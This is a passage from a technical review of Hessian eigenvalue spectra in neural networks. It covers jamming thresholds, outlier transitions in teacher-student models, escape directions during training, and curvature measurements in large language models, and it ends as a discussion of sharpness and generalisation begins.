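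With the hinge loss, the nonzero eigenvalues of G stay clear of zero as the threshold approaches. In linear regression, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian goes to zero at the peak, so the explanation there is slightly different. The difference probably arises because squared loss keeps every example in G. The rank of G then reaches p just as the fit becomes exact, and the gap between zero and the nonzero eigenvalues closes, as it does for spheres. This would also fit the squared-loss results of Singh, Lucchi and colleagues.

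Geiger, Petrini and Wyart also varied the scale of the initial outputs, using networks with two hidden layers and 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 in two classes. At a large scale the weights barely move during training, which is known as lazy training, and at a small scale the hidden layers learn new features. The peak appeared in both regimes, and averaging the outputs of 20 separately trained networks removed it in both, so it comes mainly from differences between random starting points. The threshold p* depends on the initial scale as well as on N and the architecture, and was generally lower where the averaged networks generalised better.

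### Far below the threshold

The jamming spectra describe networks that almost fit their data, but Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that were far from fitting theirs. Their first task was to predict which of four stable arrangements three atoms would settle into, given two coordinates. The best possible classifier reaches only about 80 per cent accuracy on this task. The networks had about 70 parameters, in one, two or three hidden layers, and 1,000 training examples. They repeated the study on all 60,000 MNIST images with about 4,000 parameters, so that p was less than 1 per cent of NK.

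Training had a fast phase and then a slow one, in which the parameters moved more and more slowly. Herrera Segura and colleagues measured how long the parameters took to move a set distance after t_w steps of training. On MNIST that time grew as t_w^0.709, so after ten times as many steps, the parameters took about five times as long to move the same distance. Physicists call this subaging when the exponent is below 1, and they see similar slowing in glasses. The exponent was the same for three-layer networks with between 7 and 17 units per layer.

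Depth again made little difference, although it greatly changed the loss surface. For the atom task, earlier work had found around ten local minima with one hidden layer, a thousand with two and ten thousand with three. A network with three hidden layers of one unit each slowed down in a similar way, even though a search found only one pair of minima. The slowdown does not seem to require a surface with many minima.

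At the start of training, the Hessian eigenvalues covered a wide range. By the end, most were close to zero, with some outliers that were mainly positive. Because the network used tanh units, which have no kinks, Herrera Segura and colleagues attributed the few remaining negative eigenvalues to small-batch noise.

The spectrum has a bulk with outliers even in networks that are underparameterised in all three senses, so the pattern does not require overparameterisation. The evidence covers only the rough shape of the spectrum. The loss included a penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights, which adds 0.0002 to every eigenvalue, so a direction in which the data loss is completely flat would not show up as an exact zero. The plots summarise the distribution in boxes, leave out some outliers, and do not give an outlier count to compare with the number of classes.

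### Networks that jam like spheres

The resemblance to ellipses depends on the architecture. Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, studied two-layer networks in which each hidden unit sees a separate part of the input. Only the first layer was trained, and each unit's weights were held at a fixed length. With random labels, two of their three models always had u = p at jamming, as spheres do. The third, whose hidden units have a smooth S-shaped response, had u = p at jamming only above about 1.75 examples per parameter, and u < p below that.

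Near the threshold, the number of examples that miss the margin by Δ, or clear it by Δ, follows a power law in Δ. For spheres the exponents are 0.42 and −0.41 respectively, and Franz and colleagues found the same values in all their models. Geiger and colleagues measured about 0.3 and −0.2 in ReLU networks and 0.2 and −0.16 in tanh networks. These power laws describe the examples' margins, not the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The difference in exponents also suggests that training every layer, as is usual in practice, puts a network in a different class from the simplified models. Only the ellipse-like class has the spike and gap in G.

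Training may fail to fit the data even when a solution exists. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) calculates the largest number of random labels for which a solution exists, both in very wide two-layer networks and in a single-layer model that tolerates small errors. In the single-layer model, gradient descent stopped finding solutions before the number of labels reached that limit. The jamming threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the network, and a better optimiser could move it.

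### Thresholds that parameters do not control

For networks that learn features, an exact calculation from 2025 limits the picture more sharply. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, analysed two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The labels come from another network of the same kind, plus noise, and training includes a small weight penalty. Let d be the number of inputs and κ the number of hidden units in the label-generating network, divided by d. If the trained network has at least d hidden units and the noise is very small, it can fit every example up to

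N = (d²/4)(1 + 2κ − κ²) for κ < 1, and N = d²/2 for κ ≥ 1.

If noise swamps the rule, the limit is d²/4. The trained network's width does not appear in any of these formulas.

With 200 inputs and 40 hidden units in the label-generating network, κ is 0.2 and the limit is 13,600 examples. A trained network with 2,000 hidden units therefore cannot fit 15,000 examples exactly, although its 400,000 weights give it almost 27 parameters per example. Because the hidden units square their inputs, the output depends on the weights only through a symmetric 200-by-200 matrix, which has 20,100 independent entries and cannot have negative eigenvalues. The number of independent entries also limits the rank of G to 20,100, so at least 379,900 of its eigenvalues are zero for any number of examples, even when the network cannot fit them.

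The result is consistent with the jamming bound, because Geiger and colleagues excluded polynomial units for this reason. It shows that the bound should be stated in terms of the number of effective parameters, which can be far below p. As in the jamming experiments, the test error peaked at the threshold when the weight penalty was small. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives a corresponding threshold for gradient flow, which depends on the widths of both networks and on the noise.

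In a linear model, structured labels are also easier to fit than random ones with the hinge loss, but not with squared loss. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) considers data in which a share ε of the examples have random labels and the rest follow a rule. With squared loss, the model can fit up to one example per parameter, whatever the mixture. With the hinge loss, this threshold is two if all the labels are random, and it grows as ε^(−1/3) when ε is small, so cutting ε by a factor of eight doubles it. The test error has a peak near the threshold for both losses. The hinge-loss result supports the finding that MNIST needs fewer parameters than random data.

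### More than two classes

The jamming experiments used two classes and one output. With K outputs and a hinge loss on each, every example has K conditions, so u counts example-output pairs and can be as large as NK. The same steps then give p* ≤ NK/C₀. For 10,000 examples and ten classes, the limit for ReLU networks rises from 40,000 to 400,000 parameters, if the values of C₀ and the share of kinks are the same as with one output.

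Whether the true threshold also rises with K depends on the labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged CIFAR-100 classes to vary the number of classes while keeping the same images. As the number of classes grew, small convolutional networks fitted fewer correctly labelled images but more randomly labelled ones. Their explanation is that with few classes, random labels force the network to give many dissimilar images the same label. Counting conditions alone would predict that more classes always make fitting harder. No comparable experiment has measured the spike and gap in G for many classes, where the K outliers from the class means would lie on top of them.

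## Teacher-student models: when outlier eigenvalues appear

At the jamming threshold, a large share of the eigenvalues of G changes at once, whereas in the outlier transition a single eigenvalue leaves the bulk and its eigenvector starts to point towards something the network could learn. Theorists study the outlier transition in teacher-student models, where a student network learns from examples labelled by a teacher network. They know the teacher's weights, so they can check whether an eigenvector points towards them.

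### One planted direction in a random matrix

The simplest case is the model that Granziol used for sampling noise, a random symmetric matrix W plus a true signal. Scale W so that its semicircle runs from −2 to 2, and plant a single direction in it:

M = W + θvvᵀ,

where v is a vector of length 1 and θ is the strength of the signal. If M has an eigenvalue z outside the bulk, its eigenvector u must be proportional to (z − W)⁻¹v, and z must satisfy

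vᵀ(z − W)⁻¹v = 1/θ.

Since v has no special relation to the eigenvectors of W, the left side is again m(z), the average of 1/(z − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of W. Above the bulk, m(z) is at most 1, its value at the edge, so the equation has a solution only if θ > 1. The outlier's position then follows the formula for sampling noise with t = 1:

z = θ + 1/θ.

The squared cosine of the angle between u and v is m(z)² divided by the average of 1/(z − μ)², and this ratio simplifies to 1 − 1/θ².

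With θ = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue of M is close to 2, as it would be without the planted direction. With θ = 1.1, an outlier appears at 2.009, barely outside the bulk, and the squared cosine is 0.17. With θ = 2, the outlier is at 2.5 and the squared cosine is 0.75.

Physicists and statisticians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in sample covariance matrices in 2005. There, the amount of data decides whether the signal is strong enough. Suppose that N examples have d independent features of variance 1, except that the variance along one direction is 1 + r. An outlier separates from the top of the Marchenko-Pastur band when

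N/d > 1/r²,

and it lies at (1 + r)(1 + d/(Nr)). Apart from a factor of ¼, the outlier in Liao and Mahoney's logistic regression followed the same formulas. For r = 0.5, where the threshold is four examples per dimension, more data also improves the alignment:

| N/d | Upper edge of the bulk | Outlier | Squared cosine with the planted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.49 | none | 0 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 0.45 |
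| 16 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.67 |

Extra examples leave the planted variance unchanged at 1.5, but they shrink the noise around it.

### A student wider than its teacher

Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, looked for this transition in the Hessian of a network that has not started training. The student has h hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the d inputs, and its output ŷ is the average of the h squares. The teacher has the same form with h* units and produces the label y. The loss on one example is

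½(y − ŷ)² / (a + y),

where the constant a > 0 keeps examples with unusually small or large labels from distorting the spectrum. The inputs and the student's weights are random, and h and h* stay fixed while N and d grow in a fixed ratio.

Here "overparameterised" has a fourth meaning, that the student is wider than the teacher (h > h*). The student has p = hd parameters, so p > N also holds if h > N/d.

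The Hessian's spectrum can reflect the teacher even when the student's weights are random, because R depends on the error. Each example contributes to R with a weight proportional to (ŷ − y)/(a + y), which is negative when the teacher's output is larger than the student's. This tends to happen when the input has a large component along the teacher's weights. The curvature is therefore lower along the teacher's directions than along others, and with enough data, outlier eigenvalues separate from the lower edge of the bulk. There are h × h* outliers, all at the same value, because each student unit's weights can rotate towards those of each teacher unit. In Sagun and colleagues' classifiers, however, the number of outliers did not depend on the width.

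Widening the student generally lowers the number of examples per dimension at which the outliers appear. The reason is easiest to see when h is very large. The student's output is then an average over so many random units that it is close to 1 for every input. The weights of the examples depend only on their labels, and the randomness of the student's own weights no longer blurs the signal. In this limit Annesi and colleagues calculated the threshold as

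N/d = h*(a + 1)/2.

With one teacher unit, the threshold is 1 for a = 1 and 0.505 for a = 0.01. As a approaches zero, it approaches h*/2, the smallest ratio at which any method can find a direction correlated with the teacher.

Width also affects whether the transition is continuous or abrupt. In the matrix M, the alignment between u and v grows from zero as θ passes 1, because the eigenvalue density falls to zero like a square root at the edge, so the average of 1/(z − μ)² grows without limit as z approaches the edge. Annesi and colleagues call such a transition continuous. In their model, the density can also fall exponentially fast towards the edge. The average then stays finite, so the outlier already has a nonzero alignment with the teacher when it emerges, and the transition is abrupt.

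For a given a, the transition becomes abrupt once the student exceeds a critical width, and it is always abrupt in the limit of large h. Close to the critical width, adding units can slightly raise the threshold.

This exception may not matter in practice. Where the density has a square-root edge, the smallest bulk eigenvalue of a finite matrix lies within about d^(−2/3) of the theoretical edge. Where the density thins out exponentially, the distance is of order 1/log d, because a finite matrix has hardly any eigenvalues in the thin tail. Ignoring constants, these distances are 0.01 and 0.14 for d = 1,000. The outlier can therefore become visible well before the theoretical threshold. Annesi and colleagues extrapolated the measured alignment to zero to estimate the ratio below which the outlier would carry no information. This ratio fell steadily as width increased. However, their direct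 comparison of predicted and simulated thresholds used only one student unit and one teacher unit.

### Outliers that appear during training

Training makes the weights depend on the data, which changes the threshold. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang calculated how. The labels depend on Gaussian inputs only through a few hidden directions, and gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer network. The hidden directions fall into two groups:

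- **Easy directions.** The label gives information about whether the input's component along the direction is positive or negative on average. The gradient then points along it, and a few steps are enough to start learning it.
- **Hard directions.** The component averages zero whatever the label is, even when the other hidden components are known. If the label is V², for example, it is the same for V and −V.

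A problem can have both easy and hard directions. If the label depends on two features and stays the same when they swap values, their sum is generally an easy direction and their difference a hard one. Montanari and Wang proved that after any fixed number of steps, the weights have no overlap with the hard directions when d is large. The network can learn those directions only later, through the second derivatives of the loss.

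For a single hidden unit, the Hessian is an average of gₙxₙxₙᵀ over the examples. It has the same form as in Liao and Mahoney's model, but the weight gₙ now depends on the course of training. Let V be an example's component along a hard direction and take m(z) over the bulk of this Hessian. If there is only one hard direction, their condition for an informative outlier at z can be rearranged as

average of g(V² − 1) / (1 − (d/N)·g·m(z)) = 1/m(z).

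If the weights g were unrelated to V², the left side would be zero, because V² averages 1, and this outlier would not appear. With unlimited data, the solution is the average of gV², which is the curvature along the hard direction. With limited data, the bulk spreads out and can absorb the outlier.

Above the threshold, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue below the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly along the hard direction. The loss falls as the weights move that way. The weights' initial overlap with the hard direction is only about 1/√d, but it grows exponentially and becomes sizeable after a number of steps proportional to log d.

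Montanari and Wang tested this on phase retrieval, where the labels are squares, so the hidden vector to be recovered is a hard direction. They computed thresholds for a network with one hidden unit and either of two activation functions, GeLU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU, and 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), which behaves like z² for small z.

| Activation | Threshold N/d at the start | After 10 steps | Estimated late-training limit |
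|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Flattened square | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In simulations with d from 1,000 to 4,000, the share of runs that found the hidden vector jumped from near 0 to near 1 around the late-training limits. At that point the network has several examples per parameter and is underparameterised by count, so an outlier of this kind does not require overparameterisation.

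Training raises the amount of data needed for an informative outlier. At five examples per dimension, the GeLU unit has such an outlier at the start, but the outlier disappears as the unit begins to overfit. A calculation at random weights, such as the one for the wide student, can therefore underestimate how much data gradient descent needs. The best spectral method, which weights each example to make the hidden vector stand out, needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. Gradient descent can't choose these example weights, because the loss, the activation and the earlier steps fix them.

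The outlier also gives an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later. With d = 5,000 and five examples per dimension, the GeLU unit never learned the hidden vector. With 10 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first, and the test loss dropped only after about 300 steps. With 15, the test loss dropped after about 100 steps, and with 50 the delay was hardly visible. The delay is longest just above the threshold, where the negative eigenvalue is only slightly separated from the bulk.

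The thresholds at a fixed number of steps are proved. The late-training limit also requires the dynamics to settle down. Simulations support the claim that gradient descent then follows the outlier over log d steps, but this is still a hypothesis. The theory covers a single hidden unit and very wide networks, where each unit's block of the Hessian can be treated separately, but not the widths in between.

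### Minima that turn into saddles

A negative outlier can also explain why gradient descent escapes from what look like bad local minima. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, studied phase retrieval with a single squaring unit and a loss like that of the wide student, with a = 0.01. They used the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the average number of points where a random function has zero gradient, and then tested whether the Hessian at those points has an outlier. For points with no overlap with the hidden vector, three values of N/d stand out:

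- At 2.76, the minima with the highest loss acquire a negative outlier.
- At 4.39, the minima with the lowest loss acquire one too.
- At 7.49, the formula predicts that no minima remain.

Between 4.39 and 7.49, the formula still allows exponentially many minima, but all of them have an escape direction towards the hidden vector, so they are saddles. At 6.5, this number grows roughly as e^(0.007d), or about 36 for d = 512. The formula misses the escape direction because it uses the density of eigenvalues, and one eigenvalue out of d does not change the density.

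Maillard and colleagues compared these values with gradient descent at d = 512. In the limit of large d, the initial overlap is too small to grow before the outlier present early in training disappears, but at d = 512 the overlap is about 0.04, which can be large enough. They therefore held the overlap fixed for the first 60,000 steps and then released it. About half the runs succeeded near the ratio where minima of typical loss become unstable, well before the minima disappear from the count. When gradient descent failed, the spectrum at the point where it stopped closely matched the predicted one.

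The calculation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. It also computes the average number of minima, which a few unusual datasets can inflate. A negative exponent rules out minima, but a positive one only suggests that they exist.

### The spectrum at trained minima

Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, calculated the spectrum at the end of training instead. In a tree committee machine, as in Franz and colleagues' networks, each hidden unit has its own block of inputs and only the first layer is trained, so p = d and N/d is the number of examples per parameter. The student and teacher have the same architecture. They trained the student with squared loss and a weight penalty λ, either on the teacher's output (regression) or only on its sign (classification).

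In regression, if the penalty is small, the student almost fully recovers the teacher once N exceeds p. Classification has up to three phases:

- **Few examples.** The minima behave like one connected set, and the test error is high.
- **An intermediate number.** If λ is small, the minima break up into clusters within clusters.
- **Many examples.** A single minimum close to the teacher takes over, and the test error drops sharply. With λ = 0.001 the switch is sudden, but with a larger penalty it is smooth.

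For each phase, Annesi and colleagues derived a cubic equation for the bulk of the Hessian spectrum without the penalty. Its match with the exact spectra of networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units was excellent in the first and last phases and slightly off in the clustered phase. There, the lower edge of the bulk stays at −λ. Adding the penalty back raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the edge of the full Hessian is exactly zero. These minima are barely stable, like typical minima in phase retrieval.

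In the last phase, 20 eigenvalues, one per hidden unit, detach from the lower side of the bulk, and their eigenvectors align closely with the teacher. The network is at a minimum, so the full Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and these are not escape directions. Because the student's weights already point roughly along the teacher's, a step in these directions probably changes mainly the length of each unit's weights.

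Annesi and colleagues then increased N and checked whether flatter minima had lower test error. In regression, the mean eigenvalue and the upper edge of the bulk fell with the test error, while the lower edge did so only when there were fewer examples than parameters. In classification, all three measures tracked the test error in the first phase. They were nearly unrelated to it in the clustered phase, and in the last phase the relation sometimes reversed, with flatter minima generalising worse. They compared minima across datasets of different sizes, whereas studies of flatness usually compare different minima for the same data.

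### Escape directions and class outliers

The class outliers that Papyan traced to the class means lie above the bulk, come from G and mark directions in which the loss rises steeply. An escape direction corresponds to a negative outlier, which lies below the bulk and marks a direction in which the loss falls. Like the Hessian's other negative eigenvalues, this outlier comes from R, so it can exist only when there are errors. Sagun and colleagues' plots of the 120 largest eigenvalues could not have shown an escape direction.

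The inputs in the teacher-student models also have no classes. They are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so they do not cluster around class means as images can, and the network has a single output. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether the eigenvalues that detach in the tree committee are related to class outliers. Real images vary far more along some directions than others, which can produce outliers unrelated to the labels and hide those that are related. Montanari and Wang list such inputs as an open problem.

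All the networks in these calculations have one hidden layer, and training changes only its incoming weights. The calculations therefore leave out the interaction between layers that multiplied the dominant eigenvalues by L in deep linear networks. In a deeper network, an early layer could also make a hard direction easy for the next one, so the same thresholds may not apply.

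## Language models with more training tokens than parameters

Unlike the teacher-student models, large language models have dozens of layers and learn from real text. They are also a test of the claim that overparameterisation is necessary, because most of them have far more training examples than parameters.

### Counting tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each training token is therefore one example and each entry in the vocabulary is a possible class, so N is the number of training tokens and K is the vocabulary size. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives K as 32,000 for Llama 2 and 128,000 for many recent models.

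The Allen Institute for AI published both the weights and the training data of Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training and another 150 billion for a second stage called mid-training. The smaller model therefore has about 870 training tokens per parameter.

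The model is even less overparameterised if each training token counts as K constraints, one for each output in the vocabulary. With K = 100,000, NK is about 6 × 10¹⁷, or 87 million constraints per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters would satisfy p > NK only if it were trained on fewer than 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

Developers often choose the ratio of training tokens to parameters deliberately. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives the standard "Chinchilla-optimal" budget as 20 tokens per parameter, which makes p a twentieth of N at any model size. The table also includes models from other sources. The token counts for GPT-2 and for Pythia, an open family of language models, come from *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

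| Model | Parameters p | Distinct training tokens N | N / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer test transformer | 168 million | 3 billion | 18 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Stanford version | 345 million | 9 billion | 26 |
| Pythia-12B | 11.8 billion | 300 billion | 25 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 300 billion | 1,875 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.08 trillion | 870 |

The Stanford team trained GPT-2 on 209 billion tokens in total, or about 23 passes through a dataset of 9 billion tokens. N is well above p even without counting the repeated passes.

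These models don't fit their data perfectly either. For the test transformer, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* estimates that the loss levels off at about 2.5, or a typical probability of about 8 per cent on the correct token. With 18 tokens per parameter, a loss near zero on the training text is implausible. The model is therefore underparameterised in all three senses.

### Spectra of models with up to 120 billion parameters

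In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger model). The estimates used a quarter of WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles) and 1 per cent of a news dataset. Granziol ran ten Lanczos steps, which give ten values to represent the 70 billion eigenvalues.

On WikiText, one value of 0.0145 had almost all the weight. Six others were negative, down to about −82,200, and three were positive, up to about 21,400. These nine values represent only about 50 eigenvalues, found by multiplying their weights by p. The results on the news text were similar, with a spike at about 0.000001 and extremes of −72,200 and 23,700.

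Smaller networks also have a spike near zero and a few outliers, but the largest outliers here are negative. The loss would fall steeply along those directions, which Granziol found strange for a trained model. Tests on Pythia-12B suggest that the choice of text matters. On the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, the negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. On Wikipedia text, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues but left large negative ones. A model makes bigger errors on unfamiliar text, and those errors contribute to R, the only source of negative eigenvalues.

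Granziol and Juarev again found large negative eigenvalues in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, using ten Lanczos steps and WikiText-2 passages of 64 tokens. They took the negative values as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, but called the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

Their finite-difference method may also distort the signs. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Calvo, 2026) discarded finite-difference measurements because half of the curvatures came out spuriously negative. Granziol's estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model used automatic differentiation, so finite differences cannot be the whole explanation. The results also depend on the step size ε. For Pythia-160M, outliers appeared only when ε was between about 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum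 looked like that of a random matrix.

These estimates are too coarse for counting the outliers or testing a power law. Granziol compared the value near 0.000001 with the precision of 32-bit numbers, about 0.0000001, and left open whether the bulk is exactly zero. But rounding error grows with the largest eigenvalue in magnitude. By the error formula in *HessFormer*, each Lanczos step on a matrix with an eigenvalue of −82,200 can be off by about 0.015. Both central values are closer to zero than that.

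Measuring only the top of the spectrum takes less computation but gives no information about the bulk. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) tracks an approximation to sharpness during the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters, using fewer than ten forward passes per measurement.

### Zeros that come from the sample

No one computes these Hessians on the full training set. Granziol and Juarev used 1,000 documents of at most 2,048 tokens for Pythia-160M, or at most about 2 million tokens in total. The model therefore has at least 78 parameters for each token used to measure the Hessian, although the training set has 1,875 tokens per parameter. Near-zero eigenvalues in such a measurement may come from the small sample.

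The rank bound alone does not guarantee these zeros, because 2 million tokens times a vocabulary of tens of thousands is far more than 160 million. But most of those output directions have almost no curvature. If the model spread its probability evenly over ten plausible tokens at each position, the output matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ would have only nine nonzero eigenvalues. Two million tokens would then contribute at most 18 million directions of curvature to G, so at least 88 per cent of its eigenvalues would be zero. With all 300 billion training tokens, the same calculation would not guarantee any zeros.

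For the 70-billion-parameter model, with K = 128,000, even the strict rank bound implies that G has zero eigenvalues if the sample has fewer than about 547,000 tokens.

As a check, Granziol and Juarev used a sample with 30 times as much text for Pythia-160M and saw no meaningful change. This supports the outliers they measured, but the estimate is too coarse near zero to show where the bulk comes from.

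### A spectrum resolved to ten million eigenvalues

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* resolves the spectrum of the 168-million-parameter transformer in the table much more finely. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and 3 billion tokens of web text, this model has about 146,000 constraints per parameter. The researchers ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and kept all the vectors perpendicular to each other, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, which here is about one part in 1.4 million. That covers roughly the largest 10 million eigenvalues and leaves the smallest 94 per cent unresolved. Using a sample of 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made no significant difference to the resolved part.

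At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum has a head of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, one per vocabulary entry. Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the final activations into scores for each token. The head corresponds to the class outliers in image classifiers, with thousands of classes instead of ten. It disappears at a batch size of 1,024. The researchers attribute this to the Adam optimiser's rescaling of the parameters, because they also measured the curvature after that rescaling.

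Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent s ≈ 0.96 for G and s ≈ 0.65 for the full Hessian. Between the 100,000th and the ten-millionth eigenvalue, G's eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 80 and the Hessian's by about 20. The exponent was the same at all three batch sizes, and the tail's eigenvectors were spread over the layer types roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

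The matrices include a fixed learning-rate multiplier for each layer, so they are rescaled versions of the ordinary Hessian. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) notes, for a similar matrix, that a bounded rescaling changes each eigenvalue by at most a bounded factor. Such a rescaling therefore cannot change the exponent of a long enough power law. A power law spanning two orders of magnitude may be too short to guarantee this, but Adam's rescaling left the measured tail unchanged.

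### Blocks for neurons and vocabulary entries

Part of a language model's curvature structure comes from its architecture and its many output classes. Dong and colleagues found that the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer is nearly block-diagonal when the parameters are ordered by the unit they feed into, with one block for each hidden unit and one for each class. A network with 8 hidden units and 100 classes has 108 blocks.

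For softmax cross-entropy, the output-layer block that links classes c and c′ carries the weight q_c q_c′, while the block for class c alone carries q_c(1 − q_c). At random initial weights every probability is about 1/K, so the ratio of the two is

(1/K²) / [(1/K)(1 − 1/K)] = 1/(K − 1).

This ratio is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.000008 for 128,000. In the hidden layer, the block that links two units depends on the sum, over all K classes, of the products of their outgoing weights. For a unit paired with itself, this is a sum of K squares. For two different units, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks shrinks as 1/√K.

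Dong and colleagues proved these results for Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer. In their experiments, the blocks persisted through training. They point out that a matrix can change its block structure without changing its eigenvalues, so these results do not determine the spectrum.

The head of 8,192 eigenvalues could come from the diagonal blocks of the last-layer Hessian, one for each token. The block for token c is the average of q_c(1 − q_c) times the outer product of the last-layer activations. If the activations share a strong average direction, each block has one dominant eigenvalue, which is generally larger for more common tokens. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/k with rank k (Zipf's law), so the leading eigenvalues could also follow a power law. Under this conjecture, the head depends on K and the text but not on the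 ratio of parameters to data.

Blocks made of whole layers are much less accurate. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a model with 28 layers, by a random vector, then set the vector to zero outside one layer and multiplied again. If layers did not interact, the two results would agree within that layer. The relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. In a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the cosine similarity was close to zero.

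*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that the other patterns in the Hessian vanish during training, while the blocks remain. Dong and colleagues' formula for the cross-layer part may explain why Qwen's layers are still strongly coupled. The formula is a sum weighted by the prediction errors, which shrink as a small network fits its data. A language model's errors stay large, so its layers can remain coupled.

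### Curvature exponents by layer type

Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, have three weight matrices called query, key and value. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of one such layer and checked it on a single GPT-2 transformer block. Without normalisation, the Hessian block for the value matrix grew as the square of the inputs' magnitude, and the block for the query matrix grew as about the fifth power. Layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs, reduces this difference.

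Calvo compared layer types by taking the singular values σ_k of each layer's gradient matrix and measuring the curvature h_k of the loss along the matching directions. The measurements fitted

h_k ∝ σ_k^α,

with an exponent α that depended on the layer:

| Layer type | Mean α |
|---|---|
| Convolutions in image networks | about 2 |
| Attention layers in a small GPT-2 | 1.30 |
| Fully connected layers in a small GPT-2 | 1.00 |
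| Output layer of a small GPT-2 | 4.53 |

If σ_k falls as k^(−γ), then h_k falls as k^(−αγ), so s = αγ for that layer. Across 93 layers, the median error between the predicted and measured s was about 2 per cent. The relation is algebraic, so the agreement mainly confirms that the local fits are good. A log-normal curve fitted the gradients' singular values better than a power law in most layers.

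The number of classes also changes α. When Calvo switched GPT-2 from next-token prediction to a two-class task, α rose from 0.73 to 1.59 in one type of fully connected layer. In a vision transformer, α fell from 2.25 to 1.74 in the attention layers when the number of classes went from 10 to 100.

The exponents for language models are provisional. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the detailed GPT-2 measurements come from five epochs of training on synthetic text. Calvo's appendix also lists an α of 2.02 for a GPT-2 output layer, less than half the value in the table.

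### Consequences for the necessity claim

The 168-million-parameter transformer has p < N, p < NK and a loss far above zero, yet its spectrum has both a head of large eigenvalues and a power-law tail. A power-law tail therefore does not require overparameterisation in any of the three senses.

The measured power law starts well beyond the head of the spectrum, whereas Xie and colleagues usually fitted the top 1,000 eigenvalues, which in this model would all lie inside the head. Tang and colleagues report a power law among the leading eigenvalues of language models, but this is hard to reconcile with the link they draw between the power law and overparameterisation if those models had the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. The evidence for the measured tail is also limited to a fitted slope, with no KS test or comparison with other heavy-tailed distributions.

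One objection to the claim is that text is repetitive, so the number of independent tokens is much smaller than N. That number would fall to p if only one token in 18 were independent for the test transformer, or one in 870 for Olmo 3 7B. Redundancy could therefore make p larger than the number of independent tokens for some models. For p to exceed NK in the test transformer, however, the number of independent tokens would have to be 146,000 times smaller than N. Counting fewer tokens would not make the model fit its data in either case.

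The looser claim about model capacity could still be true, because a language model can have ample capacity with far fewer parameters than training tokens. Researchers could test it by training language models of several widths on the same tokens, measuring each model's Hessian spectrum with about 1,200 Lanczos steps, and checking whether the power law disappears in the narrow ones.

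## Whether the shape of the spectrum predicts generalisation

Tang and colleagues report a power law in the spectra of language models and use it to predict generalisation, or how well a model performs on data outside its training set. If the spectrum does predict generalisation, researchers could rank models without test data.

Curvature might affect generalisation because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the training surface. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) starts from this intuition. If the surface shifts by t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss rises by about ½λt², so it rises less at a flat minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes a second argument, based on how precisely the weights must be specified. If a loss increase of 0.01 is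 acceptable, the weights must be accurate to within 0.1 along a direction with curvature 2, but only to within 1 along a direction with curvature 0.02. The weights at a flat minimum can therefore be written with fewer digits, and models with shorter descriptions should generalise better.

### Four measures, two spectra

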